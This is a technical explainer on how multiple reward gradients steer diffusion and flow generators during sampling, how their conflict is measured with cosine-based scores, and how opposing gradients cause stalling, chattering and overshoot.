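# Conflicting Reward Gradients in Guided Generation: How They Arise, How They Are Detected and What They Do to Samples

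## How do reward gradients steer a pretrained generator, and when do they conflict?

Diffusion models and flow models are neural networks that turn random noise into images, audio, robot motions and other data over a series of small steps. Once a model is trained, a user can still influence each sample during generation by supplying a reward, a function that scores finished samples. Software works out which small change to the half-finished sample would raise that score, and adds the change to the next step. Researchers call this guidance, or inference-time alignment. When the user supplies several rewards, each gives its own direction of change, and these directions can oppose one another.

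### From noise to data

A flow model starts at a point x0 of pure noise, usually an array of independent Gaussian random numbers with one entry for every pixel value, and moves it through the space of such arrays until it arrives at a data point x1. Time t runs from 0 at the noise to 1 at the data. To train the model, a developer draws a noise sample and a real image and marks the point a fraction t of the way along the straight line between them:

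x_t = (1 − t)·x0 + t·x1

The network then has to estimate the velocity x1 − x0 from x_t and t alone. These inputs don't determine which pair produced x_t, because many such lines pass close to any one point. Under a squared-error loss, the best estimate is the average velocity over all the pairs that could have produced x_t, E[x1 − x0 | x_t]. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) explains that this averaging is why randomly paired noise and images still yield one shared velocity field v(x_t, t).

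To generate, the sampler follows the field. The simplest scheme, an Euler step of length δ, is

x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ·v(x_t, t)

The steps have to be short because the averaged velocity changes along the way. A single step from noise to data is exact only if the flow is straight, a condition that *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) explains.

Guidance depends on a forecast that the velocity supplies for free. If the sample carried on at its present velocity until t = 1, it would land at

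x̂1 = x_t + (1 − t)·v(x_t, t)

This is the predicted endpoint, x̂1. For one known pair, x_t + (1 − t)·(x1 − x0) equals x1 exactly, so with the averaged velocity the formula gives E[x1 | x_t], the average of the finished samples that could follow from x_t. This average need not look like a real sample. At t = 0, with random pairing, x̂1 is the mean of the entire training set, which for portraits is a smooth blur. It sharpens into a particular person only as t approaches 1.

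Diffusion models also generate samples from noise, but through a random process. In training, the developer corrupts data with gradually increasing noise, and the network learns the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of the noisy data and points towards likelier arrays. Generation reverses the corruption and adds a little fresh noise at each step. *Diffusion Models* (2025) derives, for any such random process, a deterministic flow with the same distribution at every intermediate time, and *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) treats flow matching, the training method above, as one kind of diffusion. Results about guidance therefore mostly carry over between diffusion models and flows, though many diffusion papers count time the other way, with data at t = 0.

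### Why steer at all

The alternative is fine-tuning, which continues the training until the model produces high-reward samples more often. The fine-tuned model generates quickly, with no additional computation per sample, as *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) acknowledges, but every new reward needs its own round of training. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, list 4,800 GPU-hours for one method of fine-tuning the image model Stable Diffusion XL to human preferences and 234 for another. A preference that a company wants to build into every image may well justify that much computation, but it makes no sense for one user's wish for a single picture.

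In robotics, the reward may not exist until the robot is at work. Clémente, Brunswic and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Guidance for Flow Matching*, trained a flow model to control a simulated arm that moves a cube to a target, and it succeeded 99.8% of the time. When they placed an obstacle in the way, success fell to about 21%, because the training data had no examples of going around one. Adding the gradient of a collision cost to each step, in the plain form described below, raised success only to 36%, so the simplest form of guidance can work poorly even with a single cost.

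Fine-tuning on several rewards also usually commits the model to one fixed trade-off among them, because the rewards are summed before optimisation, as *ParetoSlider* (2026) observes. Steering lets a user change the weights from one sample to the next, but it adds computation at every step, because the usual reward gradient requires a backward pass through the reward model, the image decoder and the entire generator (Jeon and Kim, 2026, *RadAG*).

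### The target, and what exact guidance would need

*Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides a running example. It edits celebrity portraits using a pretrained flow model and pairs of text prompts, such as "sad" and "happy". The rewards come from CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. For this pair, r1 measures how well the face matches "sad", r2 measures how well it matches "happy", and the user wants both to be high.

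Wanting both needs a precise meaning, since maximising r1 + r2 without restraint would reward any array of pixels that happened to score well, face or not. The standard answer is to sample from the reward-tilted target

p′(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(r1(x) + r2(x) + …)

where p is the distribution of the base model, the pretrained generator whose weights stay fixed. Each additional point of total reward multiplies the relative probability of a face by e, about 2.7. A kind of face that the base model produces a hundred times less often than another draws level with it once its total reward is 4.6 points higher. This target also solves an optimisation problem: among all distributions, it has the highest expected reward after a penalty for departing from p (the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ). Dividing the rewards by a constant before exponentiating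 changes how heavily the penalty counts.

Summed rewards depend only on the total, so a face that scores 10 on "sad" and 0 on "happy" gets the same boost as one that scores 5 on each. Even a perfect sampler could therefore return plainly sad faces if the base model generates them more often than mixed ones.

The sampler has to act long before there is a finished face to score. What it needs at an intermediate state is the value function

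V(x_t) = log E[exp(r(x1)) | x_t]

where r is the total reward and the average runs over every finished sample x1 that could follow from x_t. At each time t the tilted process has density proportional to p_t(x_t)·exp(V(x_t)), with p_t the base model's density at that time. Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives the rule for diffusion that Ouyang and colleagues prove: the exact guided score is the base score plus ∇V(x_t).

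For flows, they derive a rule that is easier to picture. Each possible endpoint has a velocity that would carry x_t to it in a straight line. Exact guidance sums these velocities, each with weight R − 1, where R is the endpoint's exponentiated reward divided by the average over all endpoints. An endpoint with twice the average exponentiated reward gets weight 1 and pulls the sample toward it, while one with almost none gets a weight close to −1 and pushes the sample away. The gradient of V is still implicit in this rule. In *Steepest Guidance*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) give a formula linking score and velocity for straight paths from Gaussian noise, which makes the added velocity equal to ∇V(x_t) multiplied by (1 − t)/t.

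The average inside V is hard to estimate. A Monte Carlo estimate requires the sampler to complete many different faces from the same x_t and score them all, at every step. Takakura and colleagues correctly object to Ouyang and colleagues' description of such an estimate as unbiased. The logarithm of an average over finitely many draws is biased, and the bias disappears only as the number of draws grows.

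### Two shortcuts and one guided step

Most practical methods avoid computing the average. The first shortcut replaces the range of possible endpoints with the single point x̂1, so V(x_t) becomes r(x̂1). Yu and colleagues split this shortcut into two steps. They replace the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward with the average reward, and then replace the average reward with the reward of the average sample.

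Both can introduce large errors. Suppose half the faces that could follow from x_t would score 0 and the other half 10. Then V is about 9.3, because the exponential gives the good half nearly all the weight, while the plain average is 5. The reward at x̂1 could be almost anything, since x̂1 is a blend of the two kinds of face and may resemble neither. Ouyang and colleagues therefore call the approximation biased. It becomes more accurate late in sampling, when the faces still possible from x_t are similar.

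The second shortcut replaces a covariance matrix with a single number λ_t, a strength that may vary with time. Without this shortcut, once r(x̂1) stands in for V, the velocity added at x_t is the gradient of r at x̂1 multiplied by the matrix. The matrix describes which features of the finished sample are still undetermined at x_t and how they vary together. If the mouth is still undetermined but the background is settled, multiplying by the matrix allows changes to the mouth and damps changes to the background. For a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, the matrix would have nearly 39 billion entries.

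Implementations differ in how much of the covariance matrix they keep. The standard gradient-based methods, to which Jeon and Kim propose an alternative that needs less computation, differentiate the reward with respect to x_t, back through the generator. Yu and colleagues write the guidance they label g^cov-G in the same form. The backward pass applies the covariance implicitly, so λ_t sets only the overall scale. In their collision test, Clémente and colleagues differentiate with respect to x̂1 and drop the matrix, which avoids the backward pass through the generator. This choice also affects conflict, because the matrix stretches some directions more than others and can therefore change the angle between two gradients as the backward pass carries them from x̂1 to x_t.

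With gradients at x_t, the reward gradient of reward j is

g_j = ∇_{x_t} r_j(x̂1)

and plug-in guidance is steering by the sum of these gradients. (The "plug-in estimator" that Takakura and colleagues discuss is something else, an average over many sampled endpoints.) One guided Euler step with two rewards reads

x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ·v(x_t, t) + λ_t·(g_1 + g_2)

For the portrait, the generator computes v, and the formula above turns v into x̂1. CLIP scores x̂1 against "sad" and against "happy", and automatic differentiation computes the gradient of each score with respect to the pixels of x_t. The sampler then updates x_t and repeats these steps.

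Choosing λ_t is difficult. When Ouyang and colleagues steered an image model with PickScore, a network that predicts which pictures people prefer, weak guidance left the images looking unguided and strong guidance filled them with artefacts. They used only one reward, so guidance can cause artefacts even when no rewards conflict.

### When the gradients disagree

The natural way to compare two gradients is the cosine of the angle φ between them:

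cos φ = (g_1 · g_2) / (‖g_1‖·‖g_2‖)

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. Yu and colleagues define gradients as misaligned whenever the cosine is below 1. This is a very weak condition, because two random directions in a space with the 196,608 dimensions of the image above typically have a cosine within a few thousandths of zero, so unrelated rewards would normally count as misaligned. Gradient conflict is the narrower case of a negative cosine, an angle above 90 degrees. Yu and colleagues also compute a conflict score, one minus the average cosine over all pairs, which is positive whether the gradients conflict or are only misaligned.

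If the angle between g_1 and g_2 is at most 90 degrees, a small step along g_1 + g_2 raises both rewards. The step changes the first reward in proportion to ‖g_1‖² + g_1·g_2, which is positive when the cosine is zero or more, and the same holds for the second reward. At wider angles, the cosine is negative and the step is not guaranteed to raise both.

In a simplified example, the portrait is represented by two numbers, the first for tears and the second for the curve of the mouth. The "sad" gradient is (1, −2), towards more tears and a lower mouth, and the "happy" gradient is (0, 3), towards a higher mouth. Their cosine is −0.89, an angle of about 153 degrees. The sample starts at (0, 0), the base velocity is (0, 1), and both δ and λ_t are 0.1. Without guidance the next state is (0, 0.1), and with "happy" alone it is (0, 0.4). With both rewards, the gradients sum to (1, 1) and the next state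 is (0.1, 0.2), because their effects on the mouth mostly cancel. To first order, guidance has raised the "happy" score by 0.3 and lowered the "sad" score by 0.1, although the user asked for both.

The "sad" score falls because its gradient is the shorter of the two. In general, the summed step lowers a reward when the cosine between the gradients is below −a/b, where a is the length of that reward's gradient and b is the length of the other's. Two opposing gradients of equal length weaken each other, but their sum lowers neither reward. Conflict therefore depends partly on how the rewards are scaled, and doubling the scale of one reward can turn a step that raises both into one that lowers the other.

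Even when the gradients are 153 degrees apart, some steps would raise both scores. One is the direction (4, 1), which adds many more tears and a slight smile. Someone weeping with joy is a reasonable reading of "sad" and "happy" together, but the sum of the gradients does not point in such a direction. A state is Pareto stationary when no step raises every reward, so any small step fails to increase at least one of them. With two non-zero gradients, this happens only when they point in exactly opposite directions. With more, it happens when some weighted average of them, with no negative weights, is zero. The best available compromise between competing rewards is also Pareto stationary, so reaching such a point is not in itself a failure.

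All these quantities describe one state at one moment. Two rewards may agree while x̂1 is still blurry and conflict once the mouth takes shape. They can also conflict when their goals are compatible. Yu and colleagues construct two rewards that share a best point but still oppose each other elsewhere.

A cosine also doesn't indicate whether a direction leads to a plausible face. Nearly all arrays of pixels look like static, and real photographs lie close to a thin, curved set within the space of all arrays, called the data manifold. The base model learned its velocities on the lines between noise and such photographs. Reward gradients are not constrained by photographs in a comparable way, and Yu and colleagues report that CLIP's gradients can create artefacts that raise the score without making the face match the prompt any better. A sample that follows such gradients may leave the region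 where the base model's data lie, which is called off-distribution drift, whether or not the rewards agree.

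## How is conflict between rewards measured during sampling?

Plug-in guidance needs only the sum of the reward gradients, which software can compute without finding each gradient separately. Checking whether the gradients oppose one another requires computing each one. Yu and colleagues do this at the intermediate states of a sample and summarize the result as one number, the conflict score.

### Computing the score

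With G rewards, the procedure at a state x_t is:

1. Run the generator once to get the velocity, and from it the predicted endpoint x̂1.
2. Score x̂1 with every reward, and run one backward pass from each score to x_t. This yields the reward gradients g_1 to g_G.
3. Compute the cosine for each of the G(G − 1)/2 pairs, with a small constant ε added to the denominator to prevent division by zero.
4. Average the cosines over all pairs.
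5. Subtract the average from 1.

In one line:

w_raw = 1 − (2 / (G(G − 1)))·Σ_{j<k} cos φ_jk

The portrait's "sad" and "happy" gradients have a cosine of −0.89, which gives a score of 1.89. Suppose the user also asks for curly hair, and hair has its own coordinate. The new gradient is perpendicular to the other two, so the three pairwise cosines are −0.89, 0 and 0. The score drops to 1.30, even though the "sad" and "happy" gradients conflict over the mouth as much as before.

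### The thresholds and a missing formula

Yu and colleagues use the score, w_raw, to decide how much a learned correction should contribute at each step and which states to train it on. For both purposes, they first map w_raw, which they say ranges from 0 to 2, to a number w between 0 and 1. They add a state to the training set if w exceeds a threshold τ. The paper and its appendices don't give the mapping, and neither does *car guidance* (Yu, 2026), a web page about the method that restates the measure 1 − cos φ.

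This makes the thresholds hard to interpret. Yu and colleagues set τ to 0.2 for maze planning, robot manipulation and face editing, and to 0.5 for a two-dimensional benchmark. With two rewards, each threshold corresponds to an angle between the gradients, but the angle depends on the mapping:

| Assumed mapping | Angle at τ = 0.2 | Angle at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| w = w_raw, capped at 1 | 37° | 60° |
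| w = w_raw / 2 | 53° | 90° |
| w = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(w_raw − 1))) | 74° | 90° |

An uncentred logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−w_raw)), seems unlikely to be the mapping. It never falls below 0.5, so any misalignment would exceed both thresholds, yet fewer than 10% of samples on the easier benchmark tasks exceeded 0.5 before training. To reproduce the thresholds, a reader would have to look for the mapping in the released code.

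The choice of threshold affects results. On the benchmark, Yu and colleagues report the average probability that the two classifiers supplying the rewards assign to the requested labels. This was about 94% for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5. It fell to 68.4% with a threshold of 0, which admits nearly every state. They attribute the fall to unnecessary corrections at states where plain guidance already worked. A threshold of 0.8 excluded so many states that the correction remained undertrained.

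### Below 0 or below 1?

Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, define two gradients as conflicting when their inner product is negative, or equivalently when their cosine similarity is below 0. They study networks that learn to solve physical equations, where the competing gradients come from several training losses. PCGrad, an older training method that several papers have since tried in guidance, also intervenes only when the cosine similarity is below 0.

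Yu and colleagues consider this test too lenient, because gradients 60 degrees apart already add up to less than they could. They call the shortfall energy dissipation:

ΔE = (Σ‖g_j‖)² − ‖Σg_j‖² = 2·Σ_{j<k} ‖g_j‖·‖g_k‖·(1 − cos φ_jk)

The first term is the squared length the summed gradient would have if all its parts pointed the same way, and the second is its actual squared length. They argue that in training, thousands of later updates can make up for a weak one, but a sampler cannot retry a step from the same state, so they test for a cosine below 1.

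A shorter sum need not harm either reward, though. If two perpendicular gradients each have length 1, the squared length of their sum is 2, compared with 4 if they were aligned, so by this measure half the energy is lost. Yet a small step along the sum raises each reward as much as its own gradient would alone. Aligned gradients do better only because each also raises the other reward. The test at 1 therefore treats a lack of mutual benefit as a defect. Misalignment might still make guidance less accurate, as Yu and colleagues argue from an error bound, but 0 is the right threshold for testing whether one reward's gradient lowers the other reward.

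### More rewards, a lower ceiling

The range of 0 to 2 holds only for two rewards. Scale every gradient to length 1 and call the results u_1 to u_G. The squared length of their sum can't be negative, so

‖Σu_j‖² = G + 2·Σ_{j<k} cos φ_jk ≥ 0

Dividing by the number of pairs shows that the average cosine is at least −1/(G − 1), so the score is at most G/(G − 1). This maximum is 2 for two rewards, 1.5 for three and 1.25 for five. It is lower for three rewards than for two because three directions can't all be opposite to one another and can be at most 120 degrees apart. A score of 1.5 is therefore the worst possible for three rewards, but two rewards reach it well before their gradients are directly opposed.

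A threshold tuned on pairs of rewards thus means something different for larger sets. Dividing the score by its maximum possible value would cap it at 1 for every G, but perpendicular gradients would then score 0.5 with two rewards and 0.8 with five.

Averaging also hides a single gradient that opposes the rest. Suppose four of five gradients are identical and the fifth is their exact opposite. Six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. No step can raise all five rewards, so the state is Pareto stationary. Two perpendicular gradients get a higher score of 1, even though a single step can raise both of their rewards. If the five gradients have equal length, a step along their sum moves in the direction of the four identical gradients and lowers the fifth reward three times as fast as the fifth gradient alone would raise it.

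The lowest cosine, which is −1 in the example above, would show that one gradient opposes the others. The share of pairs with a negative cosine would also show this. It would be 0.4 in the example and 0 for two perpendicular gradients. *HY-WU (Part I)* (2026) calls this share the conflict ratio and reports it alongside the mean cosine when comparing training gradients across 60 image-editing tasks, with 200 samples from each.

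It is not clear which measure of conflict is most informative. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding--Generation Trade-off?* (2026) examines models trained both to interpret images and to generate them, and correlates several gradient measures with the trade-off between the two skills. The correlation was −0.19 for the magnitude of conflict, 0.12 for its rate and −0.07 for the overall cosine. All three are weak, and their signs differ. They were measured in training, where gradients are taken with respect to the model's weights, so they may not hold for sampling. Still, anyone who reports a single conflict number for a sampler should show that it predicts something about the samples.

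### Unrelated rewards score about 1

The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The original Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image of 64 by 64 positions with four channels, or 16,384 numbers, so the standard deviation is 1/128, about 0.008. Two unrelated rewards would nearly always score between 0.97 and 1.03.

A score near 1 may therefore mean only that the rewards are unrelated. Under each of the three mappings in the table, such a pair would pass the threshold of 0.2 that Yu and colleagues use for faces. Real reward gradients aren't random, however. They pass back through the same generator and often the same reward network, which can confine them to far fewer effective directions and widen the spread of their cosines. Measuring, on the same model, pairs of rewards known to be unrelated would give a better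 baseline than 1/√d.

Counting negative cosines isn't enough to establish conflict, since about half of all random cosines are negative. *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026) describes training a video model with an additional objective that makes points move consistently from frame to frame. In the last 100 steps of three runs, the additional gradient had a negative cosine with the main one in 41%, 58% and 53% of updates, while the mean cosine stayed within 0.004 of zero. The paper concludes that conflict is frequent and that the average hides it, but unrelated gradients would also produce a mean near zero and negative cosines in about half of updates. The spread of the cosines is needed to distinguish the two cases. Cosines of −0.3 and +0.3 that cancel in the mean are evidence of real conflict, while cosines of ±0.005 are not.

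### The choice of coordinates

Cosines at x_t and at x̂1 can differ, because the backward pass through the generator multiplies every gradient by the same matrix:

g_j = Jᵀ·∇r_j(x̂1)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of x̂1 with respect to x_t, and Jᵀ is its transpose. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) gives guidance in this form for a reward that falls with the squared distance from a target, so the gradient at the endpoint points at the target.

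Suppose x̂1 is at (0, 0) and two such rewards have their targets at (1, 3) and (1, −3). The gradients at the endpoint x̂1 point along these two directions, and their cosine is −0.8. Now suppose J shrinks the second axis tenfold, because that feature of the sample is nearly settled and changing it in x_t has little effect on x̂1. The gradients at x_t then point along (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), with a cosine of about 0.83. The same two rewards at the same moment therefore have a conflict score of 1.8 when measured at x̂1 and 0.17 when measured at x_t.

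When the sampler adds the gradients g_j to x_t, the cosine at x_t is the relevant one. When a method adds the endpoint gradient directly to x_t, as Clémente and colleagues did, neither cosine measures the conflict correctly. In the example, a small step of x_t along (1, 3) changes the second reward in proportion to (1, 3)·(1, −0.3) = 0.1. The second reward therefore rises slightly, although one would expect a large loss from the endpoint cosine of −0.8.

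The inner product between the step actually taken and the reward gradient at x_t equals the first-order change in the reward, so it is the same in any coordinates as long as the step and the gradient use the same ones.

Hattler and colleagues describe a similar problem in training. A method called ConFIG finds an update direction that opposes none of the training losses, then passes it to Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam rescales each coordinate separately and mixes in earlier updates, so the resulting direction may oppose one of the losses again.

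### What an angle leaves out

The cosine between two gradients does not depend on their lengths, but whether a step along their sum lowers a reward partly does. With a cosine of −0.1, the conflict score is only 1.1, yet the step lowers the reward with the shorter gradient if the other gradient is more than ten times as long. Two gradients of equal length with a cosine of −0.9 have a conflict score of 1.9, but a step along their sum lowers neither reward.

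Very short gradients cause a further problem, because the score doesn't show when only one reward is active. In the maze tasks of Yu and colleagues, the reward for avoiding an obstacle centred at c is −exp(−‖x − c‖²/σ²), with σ = 2. Ten units from c, its gradient is about 7 × 10⁻¹¹ long, so the obstacle has practically no influence. If ε is even smaller, the cosine gives this gradient the same weight as any other. If ε is much larger than the product of the two gradients' lengths, the cosine is near 0 and the pair scores 1, as a perpendicular pair would.

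Energy dissipation does take length into account, since each pair counts in proportion to ‖g_j‖·‖g_k‖. But it increases a hundredfold when all rewards are multiplied by ten, so its values are hard to compare between tasks. A ratio of lengths avoids this because it doesn't change when all rewards are scaled together. *EbbFlow* (2026), a paper on training generators that need few steps, splits a training gradient into two parts. It reports the angle between the whole gradient and one part, and the whole gradient's length divided by that part's length. A length ratio well below 1 means that the other part cancels most of the first. For guidance, one could divide the length of the summed gradient by the sum of the separate lengths, which gives 0.27 for the portrait.

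A cosine also describes only an infinitesimal step. Suppose a mouth is at a height of 0 and two rewards both favour a higher one. The first reward peaks at 0.1 and falls off evenly on both sides, and the second peaks at 1. Both gradients initially point upwards, so the score is 0. A guided step of 0.3 overshoots the first peak and leaves the first reward lower than it was. The gradients are then opposed and the score is 2. The first reward's curvature could have been used to predict this, but the direction of its gradient was not enough.

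In *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing*, Zhang and Chen (2026) raise this objection for photo editing, where one reward measures the requested change and another measures fidelity to the original. They argue that a direction that avoids conflict at the current state can still lead to a bad trajectory, because the remaining steps carry the change forward. Their method takes a trial step along each gradient, recomputes the predicted endpoint and differentiates the reward there. For a trial step αg along a gradient g, this gives approximately g + 2αHg, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the result includes curvature. However, the method evaluates each reward only after a step along its own gradient, so it doesn't directly test how much an edit step would reduce fidelity.

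Errors in the reward models' gradients also shrink the measured cosine. Suppose each measured gradient is the true one plus an independent random error whose squared length is k times that of the true gradient. In high dimensions, the measured cosine is then about the true cosine divided by 1 + k. With k = 9, a true cosine of −0.9 appears as −0.09. In 16,384 dimensions that is still more than eleven standard deviations from zero, so a small negative cosine can reflect a severe conflict. Averaging over several views of the image reduces this noise. Yu and colleagues' settings for face editing include 150 "cutouts", which usually means random crops in CLIP-guided generation.

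Errors that two gradients share, by contrast, make them look more alike. *Reward Lightning* (2026) measures the cosine between the gradients of two training objectives for a video generator, one for realism and one for human preference, averaged over 1,000 updates. The cosine was −0.14 when the preference model worked on pixels and −0.06 when it had a separate network. It rose to 0.41 when both objectives used the same network and the same compressed representation. The paper treats the rise as a reduction in conflict. That may be correct, but what people prefer in a video had not changed, and gradients that pass through the same network could also resemble each other because of that network's peculiarities.

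### Other measures used during sampling

Cosines can also compare influences that don't come from reward functions. Bang, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Triadic Dynamics Aware Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, used a flow model to enlarge low-resolution photographs eightfold. One influence pulls the sample towards agreement with the low-resolution original. The other is classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of a text prompt by amplifying the difference between the model's velocities with and without it. Bang and colleagues computed the cosine between the two resulting changes in velocity at every step and averaged it over 100 images.

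Bang and colleagues found that the cosine between the change from text guidance and the change that preserves the original photograph was mostly negative near the noise end and approached zero as the image took shape. They conclude that the misalignment diminishes. Under Yu and colleagues' definition it would persist to the end, because a cosine of 0 gives a conflict score of 1. The looser test, which counts only negative values as conflict, fits the evidence better here. Bang and colleagues prove that the inner product of the two changes determines, to first order, how additional text guidance affects the mismatch with the original photograph, so when the inner product is zero, additional guidance has no first-order effect on that mismatch.

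Stronger text guidance made the early cosines more negative. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its cosine with another vector, so the stronger guidance must have changed the directions. It can do this both by moving the sample to different states and by shifting the predicted endpoint from which the sampler computes the pull towards the photograph. Conflict measured at one guidance strength therefore does not reliably predict conflict at another.

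Bang and colleagues also track the cosine between the sampler's total movement and the base model's score, which points towards more likely images. Strengthening either influence lowered this cosine, and adding random noise during sampling raised it. It can detect a problem that comparing rewards would miss, because the gradients of two rewards can point in exactly the same direction while both pull the sample away from realistic images.

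*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) replaces the angle with a required rate of progress. One cost takes priority over the others, and a proposed update passes if its inner product with that cost's gradient is at least φ. This threshold is positive whenever the cost is away from its desired value, but it never exceeds a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length, so the required progress is never more than the gradient can provide. An update with a positive cosine can still fail if it reduces the cost too slowly.

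### The cost of separate gradients

Software can differentiate a sum of any number of rewards in one backward pass through the generator. Computing the gradients separately takes one pass per reward, and the training algorithm of Hattler and colleagues likewise lists m backward passes for m losses. If a backward pass through the generator takes about as long as a forward pass and the reward models are comparatively small, an ordinary guided step takes about as long as two forward passes, and a step with three separate gradients takes about as long as four. Computing the cosines adds almost no time, since the inner products for three gradients of 16,384 numbers need about 50,000 multiplications.

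The timings that Yu and colleagues report don't isolate the time added by computing separate gradients. Plain guidance took 11.08 seconds per face, their own method 11.26 seconds and PCGrad 13.45 seconds. Their method needs separate gradients to compute the score, yet it took under 2% longer than plain guidance, which suggests that their implementation of plain guidance already computed the gradients one by one. A developer who starts from a single backward pass should expect a larger increase.

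Stopping the gradient calculation at the predicted endpoint takes less compute. Jeon and Kim name two guidance methods, LAGS and QGF, that avoid the backward pass through the generator by replacing the Jacobian with a finite-difference approximation or with the identity matrix. With the identity, the gradients at x_t and x̂1 are the same, so in the earlier example the sampler would record a cosine of −0.8 instead of the exact value of +0.83.

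Checking for conflict only every few steps also saves time, but it can miss a brief conflict. Alternatively, each reward can be logged at x̂1 from one step to the next, which needs no additional backward passes. A drop in a reward could come from the other rewards or from the base model's own velocity.

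## How do opposing gradients stall a sample or make its path erratic?

What opposing gradients do to a sample over a whole run depends on their angle, on how long the steps are and on how quickly the gradients change from place to place. A portrait with a single coordinate is enough to separate three effects that are easy to confuse. Let x be the curve of the mouth, and let "happy" score highest at 3 and "sad" at −3:

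r1(x) = −(x − 3)²/2

r2(x) = −(x + 3)²/2

At first the example has no base velocity, and x is both the sample and its predicted endpoint. The two gradients are 3 − x and −3 − x, which sum to −2x.

### Stalling

The sample slows down well before it reaches x = 0. At x = 2 the gradients are 1 and −5, which sum to −4, but at x = 0.1 they are 2.9 and −3.1, which sum to only −0.2. At x = 0 they are +3 and −3, so they cancel and the sample stops, although neither reward is at its peak.

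The sampler is working correctly here. The total reward is −x² − 9, which has its only maximum at 0, so the balance point is a compromise rather than a spurious equilibrium. A user who hoped for a clear expression may dislike the straight mouth, but it results from adding the two scores, and a better sampler would find the same point.

### Chattering

Some samplers rescale the reward gradient to a fixed length. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) does this because the guidance gradients differed in order of magnitude from the base model's score. *Diamond Maps* (2026) also divides the reward gradient by its length before adding it to other terms.

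Suppose a sampler rescales the summed gradient so that every step is 0.3 long. At 0.1 the sum points left, so the sample jumps to −0.2. There the sum points right, so the sample jumps back to 0.1. The sample alternates between these two positions until sampling ends, and its final position depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

With "happy" alone, the sample would still bounce between 3.1 and 2.8, because the step stays long when the gradient becomes short. Conflict only changes where the sample bounces, from the peak of one reward to the balance point between two.

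Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, analysed chattering in DPS, a widely used form of plug-in guidance for recovering images from incomplete measurements. Its usual schedule divides the gradient of the squared mismatch by the mismatch, so the guidance step doesn't shrink near the target. In a two-dimensional test with one reward, the target was a second coordinate of 1.5 and the steps were 0.35 long. Samples jumped across the target line at every step, and 10,000 finished samples filled a band reaching 0.35 to either side of it. This was a large error, since the base distribution's standard deviation was only about 0.22. Chattering did less harm in a test with handwritten digits, where the classifier still assigned very high confidence to the requested digit even though successive late steps pointed in nearly opposite directions.

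Taking more steps doesn't help this version of DPS, because the length of each guidance step doesn't depend on how many there are. Porteous and colleagues propose an implicit step, which uses the gradient at the point where the step lands. A sample within reach of the target then lands on it, and in the two-dimensional test every sample finished on the line. Switching guidance off early also stops the bouncing, but then nothing pulls the sample towards the target in the remaining steps.

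Rescaling each reward gradient separately causes a different problem. Everywhere between −3 and 3, the two gradients become +1 and −1 and cancel. A sample that starts at 5 moves left and stops just past 3, with "happy" almost fully satisfied and "sad" ignored. The total reward there is about −18, compared with −9 at the compromise.

### Overshoot

If the sampler uses the unscaled gradients with a step size of 1.2, each step with "happy" alone multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the sample jumps past the peak but lands much closer to it each time. With both rewards, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2.4 = −1.4, so a sample at 0.1 moves to −0.14, then to 0.196, and is 2.9 away from the balance point after ten steps.

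Each reward behaves well alone, but adding their gradients doubles the total curvature from 1 to 2, whether or not the rewards agree. Stability here requires the step size multiplied by the total curvature to be below 2. Two copies of "happy" also give a factor of −1.4, although their conflict score is 0 throughout, so conflict is not needed for the instability. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them would restore the factor of −0.2.

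The margin between strong and unstable guidance can be narrow. *Guided Diffusion Sampling on Function Spaces with Applications to PDEs* (2025) tests several guidance weights on physical equations. When predicting flow through a porous material, the error fell from 6.92% at a weight of 1,000 to 2.49% at 10,000, but sampling diverged at 20,000. For the inverse problem, the error was lowest at 50,000. A guidance strength tuned for one reward may therefore be too high once a second is added, for reasons unrelated to the angle between their gradients.

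Curvature can still make a conflict worse. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which introduced PCGrad, describes a "tragic triad" in training: conflicting gradients, one gradient much longer than the other, and high curvature. Then the first-order estimate overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the loss on the other. The same happens on the line. At x = 2, "sad" dominates because its gradient is −5 and that of "happy" is 1. A step size of 0.3 moves the sample to 0.8. The first-order estimate is that "sad" will gain 6 and "happy" will lose 1.2, but the actual gain is 5.28 and the actual loss is 1.92.

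*When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) looks for the triad in the training of an image-recognition model on two objectives. Gradient lengths differed greatly in 51.7% of steps, and the measured curvature reached about a million. The curvature alone doesn't show that the steps were too long, because that also depends on the step size. Like other measurements from training, these are only indirect evidence about sampling.

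Halving the guidance strength helps distinguish the three effects. On the line, a stalled sample still settles at 0, and chattering continues at half the amplitude. Overshoot disappears because the factor for the pair changes from −1.4 to −0.2.

### The energy trap

The "happy" and "sad" rewards above cannot produce a spurious equilibrium because each is a single dome, and the sum of two such domes also has only one peak. Yu and colleagues therefore use rewards with two peaks each. Both rewards have a peak at (8, −8), where a sample would score highest on both. Their other peaks are in different places, and the sum has an additional, lower maximum where the gradients oppose each other. The researchers call the region around this maximum an energy trap, where energy is the negative of the total reward.

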